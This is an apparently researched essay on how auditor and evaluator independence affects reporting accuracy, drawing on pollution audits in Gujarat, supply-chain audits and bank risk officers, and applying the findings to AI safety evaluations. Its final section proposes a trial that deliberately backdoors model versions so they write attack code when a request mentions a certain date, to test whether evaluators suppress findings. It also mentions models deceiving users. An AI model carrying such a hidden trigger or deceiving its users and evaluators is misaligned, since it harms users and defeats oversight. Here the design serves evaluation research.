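Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

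Results can cluster below a limit even when they are reported honestly. Plants may clean up just enough to comply, or a regulator may set the limit at a level that most plants already meet. Both explanations are unlikely here because the true readings, taken in back-checks, did not cluster this way.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants themselves reported about 84% of readings within the limits, while back-checks found about 56%, so the auditors were hiding roughly two in three violations. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or 81%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, and auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

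The new system might have worked by attracting better auditors. To check this, Duflo and colleagues looked at firms that worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. Its equipment and knowledge did not change between plants, so competence is a poor explanation for the difference. In the smaller set of readings with matching back-checks, the same-firm difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

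About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because the worst polluters released cleaner wastewater. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

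The penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and they did not clean up. Similarly, if nobody acts on an AI evaluator's warning, making the evaluator more independent may improve the report without making the model safer.

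### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment shows that the package caused the change, but not which parts of it mattered, because every plant under the new system got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. The package changed how auditors were appointed, removed and paid, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor replace one it disliked. It did not give auditors new investigative powers, and auditors in both groups still arranged their visits in advance.

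The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses started. There was no similar jump at the other plants. The bonuses probably made auditors more honest, but the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so having a different auditor may have contributed to the jump.

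The threat of a second measurement may also by itself improve reports, even from an auditor whom the company chose. When the colleges back-checked plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms whose clients had recently been visited began to report more accurately at such plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

They doubt that any single part would be enough for long. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the back-checks found. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody checked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to skip it. Even the full package might weaken after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

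### Who pays, and who comes back

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what affects how likely such auditors are to report problems. It analyses nearly 17,000 audits in which one large auditing firm checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries followed their customers' rules on labour conditions.

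Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the customer, paid for the audit, and when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations.

These results on pay and appointment are correlations. A supplier that offers to pay may already be confident that its factory is in good order, and an auditing firm may send people back to the factories that are easiest to inspect. The study also counts violations that auditors reported, so a low count can mean either a safe factory or a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers could compare auditors' reports with separate back-checks.

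Another study of how evaluators are paid compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, while the other charged investors. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, the gap between the ratings was wider when the first agency probably had more business at stake. This is also a correlation, but it is consistent with the findings from the factory audits.

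Short and colleagues offer two reasons why a returning auditor might report less. She may have become friendly with the managers, which is a problem of independence. She may also concentrate on the faults she found last time and miss new ones, which can happen even without a conflict of interest. An evaluator who caught one AI model deceiving its users might spend most of her time on deception in the next model and overlook its skill at hacking.

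Rotating people without losing their experience would remedy both problems. An evaluation organisation could keep working with the same developer but send different staff each time.

### Reporting to the board

Internal auditors' professional rules favour a direct reporting line to the board. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) tested the effect of such a line in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed different levels of fraud risk, reporting either to management or to the audit committee, a group of directors.

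The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, so they gave lower risk ratings than they did when reporting to management. Because the researchers controlled whom the auditors reported to, the study is evidence that the reporting line caused the difference. But the auditors had no real job at stake in the experiment, so the effect at work could be larger or smaller.

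The finding makes sense if the auditor's manager still controls her career. A warning to management lets him fix the problem quietly, but a warning to the committee reveals it to the people he answers to. Boeing's safety representatives also worried about the consequences of speaking up. An AI developer that gives its evaluators access to the board but lets the head of research set their bonuses may therefore get milder warnings.

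Norman and colleagues also had auditors break the assessment of fraud risk into parts, which did not affect internal auditors the way it affects external ones. Results from external auditors, such as those in Gujarat, may therefore not apply to a company's own employees.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators are more accurate when they are further from sales, even within the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team may also have had better information or different skills, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of independence.

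### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks' chief risk officers resemble AI evaluation staff more closely than outside auditors do, because they are employees who may have to say that a profitable activity is too dangerous. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank lost 38% of its value.

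The data on reporting lines covered 85 mostly larger banks. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than the other banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 to 37 points lower. These differences are huge, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could strongly affect the results.

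The study also cannot show that the reporting line caused the difference. A cautious board might insist on hearing from its risk officer and, separately, refuse to buy risky mortgages. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical instrument to account for such hidden differences. They measured share prices and profits, not what the officers told anyone. A bank could lose money because its board ignored an officer's accurate warning, or avoid losses by luck.

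Some formal signs of good oversight were not associated with better results. Seating the chief risk officer among the bank's top executives made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. In one set of estimates, a bank with such a committee needed six or seven committee meetings a year to match a bank without one, but only about 20 of the 85 banks had a committee.

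A larger share of independent directors did not help either, and in some analyses it was associated with lower returns. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards may have pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Directors who are independent of a chief executive can still share his wish for growth. An AI developer's directors may be as keen on a launch as its managers, and reporting to them would then do little to help a worried evaluator.

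Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies with a single index. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and other signs of the officer's power. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (less exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk later.

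In an earlier version of their study, covering 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison between banks, because an unchanging culture of caution could not produce the link between stronger risk offices and lower risk. The link is still a correlation, since a bank that became more cautious might strengthen its risk office and cut its risks in the same year. The index also combines independence with seniority and resources, so the study suggests that a powerful risk office is useful but doesn't show whether that power came from its reporting line.

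### The evidence for each feature

The table groups the results by the features of structural independence. Pay has its own row because it changed in the strongest study.

| Feature | Evidence | Cause or correlation | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random; Short and colleagues compared new and returning auditors | Cause for the Gujarat package; correlation for returning auditors | How much random assignment achieves alone |
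| Removal protection | Plants in Gujarat could not replace an assigned auditor | Cause, but only as part of the package | Whether protecting employees from dismissal has the same effect |
| Reporting line | Norman and colleagues found lower risk ratings; Aebi and colleagues found better bank returns | Cause for the ratings; correlation for the returns | Whether a line to the board helps if directors also control pay and dismissal |
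| Investigative powers | None of these studies varied them | Neither | How much more evaluators find with better access |
| Pay | A central fund paid auditors in Gujarat; suppliers or customers paid for factory audits | Cause for the Gujarat package; correlation for factory audits | Whether flat pay works without back-checks |

The results for reporting lines conflict less than they seem to, because Norman's auditors judged a case in an experiment, while the banks' results reflect years of decisions by many people. Reporting directly to a board could frighten an employee and still help a board that wants to hear bad news. Neither study shows what happens when the employee also has a secure job.

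### What carries over to AI?

A second laboratory can check a pollution reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, then compare the result with a numerical legal limit. An AI back-check could repeat a test on laboratory protocols and confirm that a model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly. But it could not establish that a score of 62 means an amateur could make a pathogen, so honest evaluators who agree on the score may still disagree about the danger.

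Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would therefore be risky. If their bonuses depended on matching a back-check, they would earn more by using the test the checkers prefer and less by finding a danger that test missed. A developer or regulator could use back-checks to catch invented scores and selective reruns, and pay evaluators a flat fee for everything else.

AI back-checks could be more exact than those in Gujarat in one respect. A factory's emissions vary, so a higher reading ten days after an audit does not prove that the auditor lied, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that its evaluators tested. The checker would also need the same safeguards, settings and computing power as the evaluators, and would have to run the test several times because a model's answers can vary.

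The developer usually owns the computers that can run the model, so it could give the checker a different version, by mistake or deliberately. To prevent this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files before testing began, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The checker would then recalculate the code on a machine the developer did not control. That machine could stay inside the developer's building to protect the model from theft.

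A back-check on the developer's premises would be very hard to keep secret, but the internal evaluators only need to be unsure which results someone will check. Choosing those results at random after the evaluators have filed them would ensure this. Auditors in Gujarat knew that the colleges would repeat about one reading in five, but they didn't know which readings.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models. Choosing at random among three evaluators does little to make them independent of the developer if two of them also do other business with it.

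Attracting more evaluators would make a lottery more useful but could also make evaluators more lenient. Earlier research reviewed by Short and colleagues found that auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can matter more in a market with few firms, though they add that America's recent financial history shows reputation is not enough. They also suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI developer.

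### Comparing inside and outside evaluations

Comparing the outside evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged in 2026 with internal evaluations of the same models would not isolate the effect of independence. Transluce, for example, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception. If it finds something that OpenAI's staff did not report, the staff may have been under pressure to leave it out, but Transluce may also be better at finding deception or have benefited from seeing the staff's work first.

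Transluce has less access than OpenAI's staff and only six weeks, so if it finds less than they did, that would not show that independence is useless. A fair comparison would have evaluators of similar skill test the same version of a model with the same tools and the same amount of time, varying only the company's control over them.

### A trial that could isolate independence

Researchers could train several versions of an openly available model and hide a dangerous behaviour in half of them. One version might write working attack code whenever a request mentions a particular date, but otherwise behave normally. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they would know which versions had it, and that would settle whether a warning was correct.

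They would then recruit experienced evaluators and give them all the same training, tools, hours and flat fee. A sponsor playing the developer would earn money each time a version passed. For every evaluation, the researchers would randomly decide four things:

- whether the sponsor or a lottery chose the evaluator
- whether the sponsor could drop the evaluator from later rounds
- whether the report went first to the sponsor, who could ask for changes, or directly to an outside panel
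- whether the evaluator could demand extra records or had to rely on what the sponsor offered

Each protection would apply to about half of the evaluations, in every combination with the others. The researchers could therefore use all the reports to estimate the effect of each protection, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. Duflo and colleagues expect that some protections work only in combination, but the researchers would need a larger trial to test this.

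The testing software would record everything the evaluators did, so the researchers could tell whether an evaluator had missed a danger or found it and left it out of her report. If protected evaluators found as many dangers as unprotected ones but reported more of them, the protection would have reduced suppression. If they also found more, they may have felt freer to look where findings would be unwelcome, or the extra records may have helped. Results from the safe versions would show whether protection only made evaluators raise more false alarms.

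The number of reports the trial needed would depend on the size of the effect. Suppose that evaluators leave the hidden danger out of 30% of reports without a protection and 15% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of reports on dangerous versions in each group is:

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

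The trial would need about 236 such reports in total, plus reports on safe versions. If the protection cut omissions by 80%, from 30% to 6%, fewer than 40 reports per group would be enough. Each evaluator could write several reports, but one person's reports tend to be similar, so the trial would need somewhat more than these figures.

The main weakness of this trial is that the pressure would be mild. An evaluator who might lose a few weeks of contract work has less to fear than an employee with a career and shares at stake. Even if the trial found no effect, pressure at a real developer could still be harmful.

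A second trial, run inside several developers, would be more realistic. Before each release, a lottery could select half of the planned safety tests. Evaluators would know which tests were selected, and the raw results of those tests would go to an outside body and to managers at the same time. Results of the other tests would go to managers first, as usual. Outside checkers would later repeat a random sample of tests from both halves on a saved copy of the model.

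The researchers could then compare how often the team reran each kind of test, how far its scores differed from the back-checks, and whether scores clustered just below the developer's thresholds. Clustering could have an honest explanation, because a developer may add safeguards until a model narrowly passes. The same evaluators would run both kinds of test, as some audit firms did in Gujarat, so differences in skill would not affect the comparison. But managers might become more careful about all the tests, which would make the protection look less effective than it was.

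One team's tests at one company would be too few and too alike, so the trial would have to cover several developers and releases. Companies might refuse to join because the results could embarrass them. A legislature that requires audits could make the lottery part of the requirement. In Gujarat, the regulator told the selected plants by letter that the new rules applied to them, and they submitted audits at about the same rate as the other plants.
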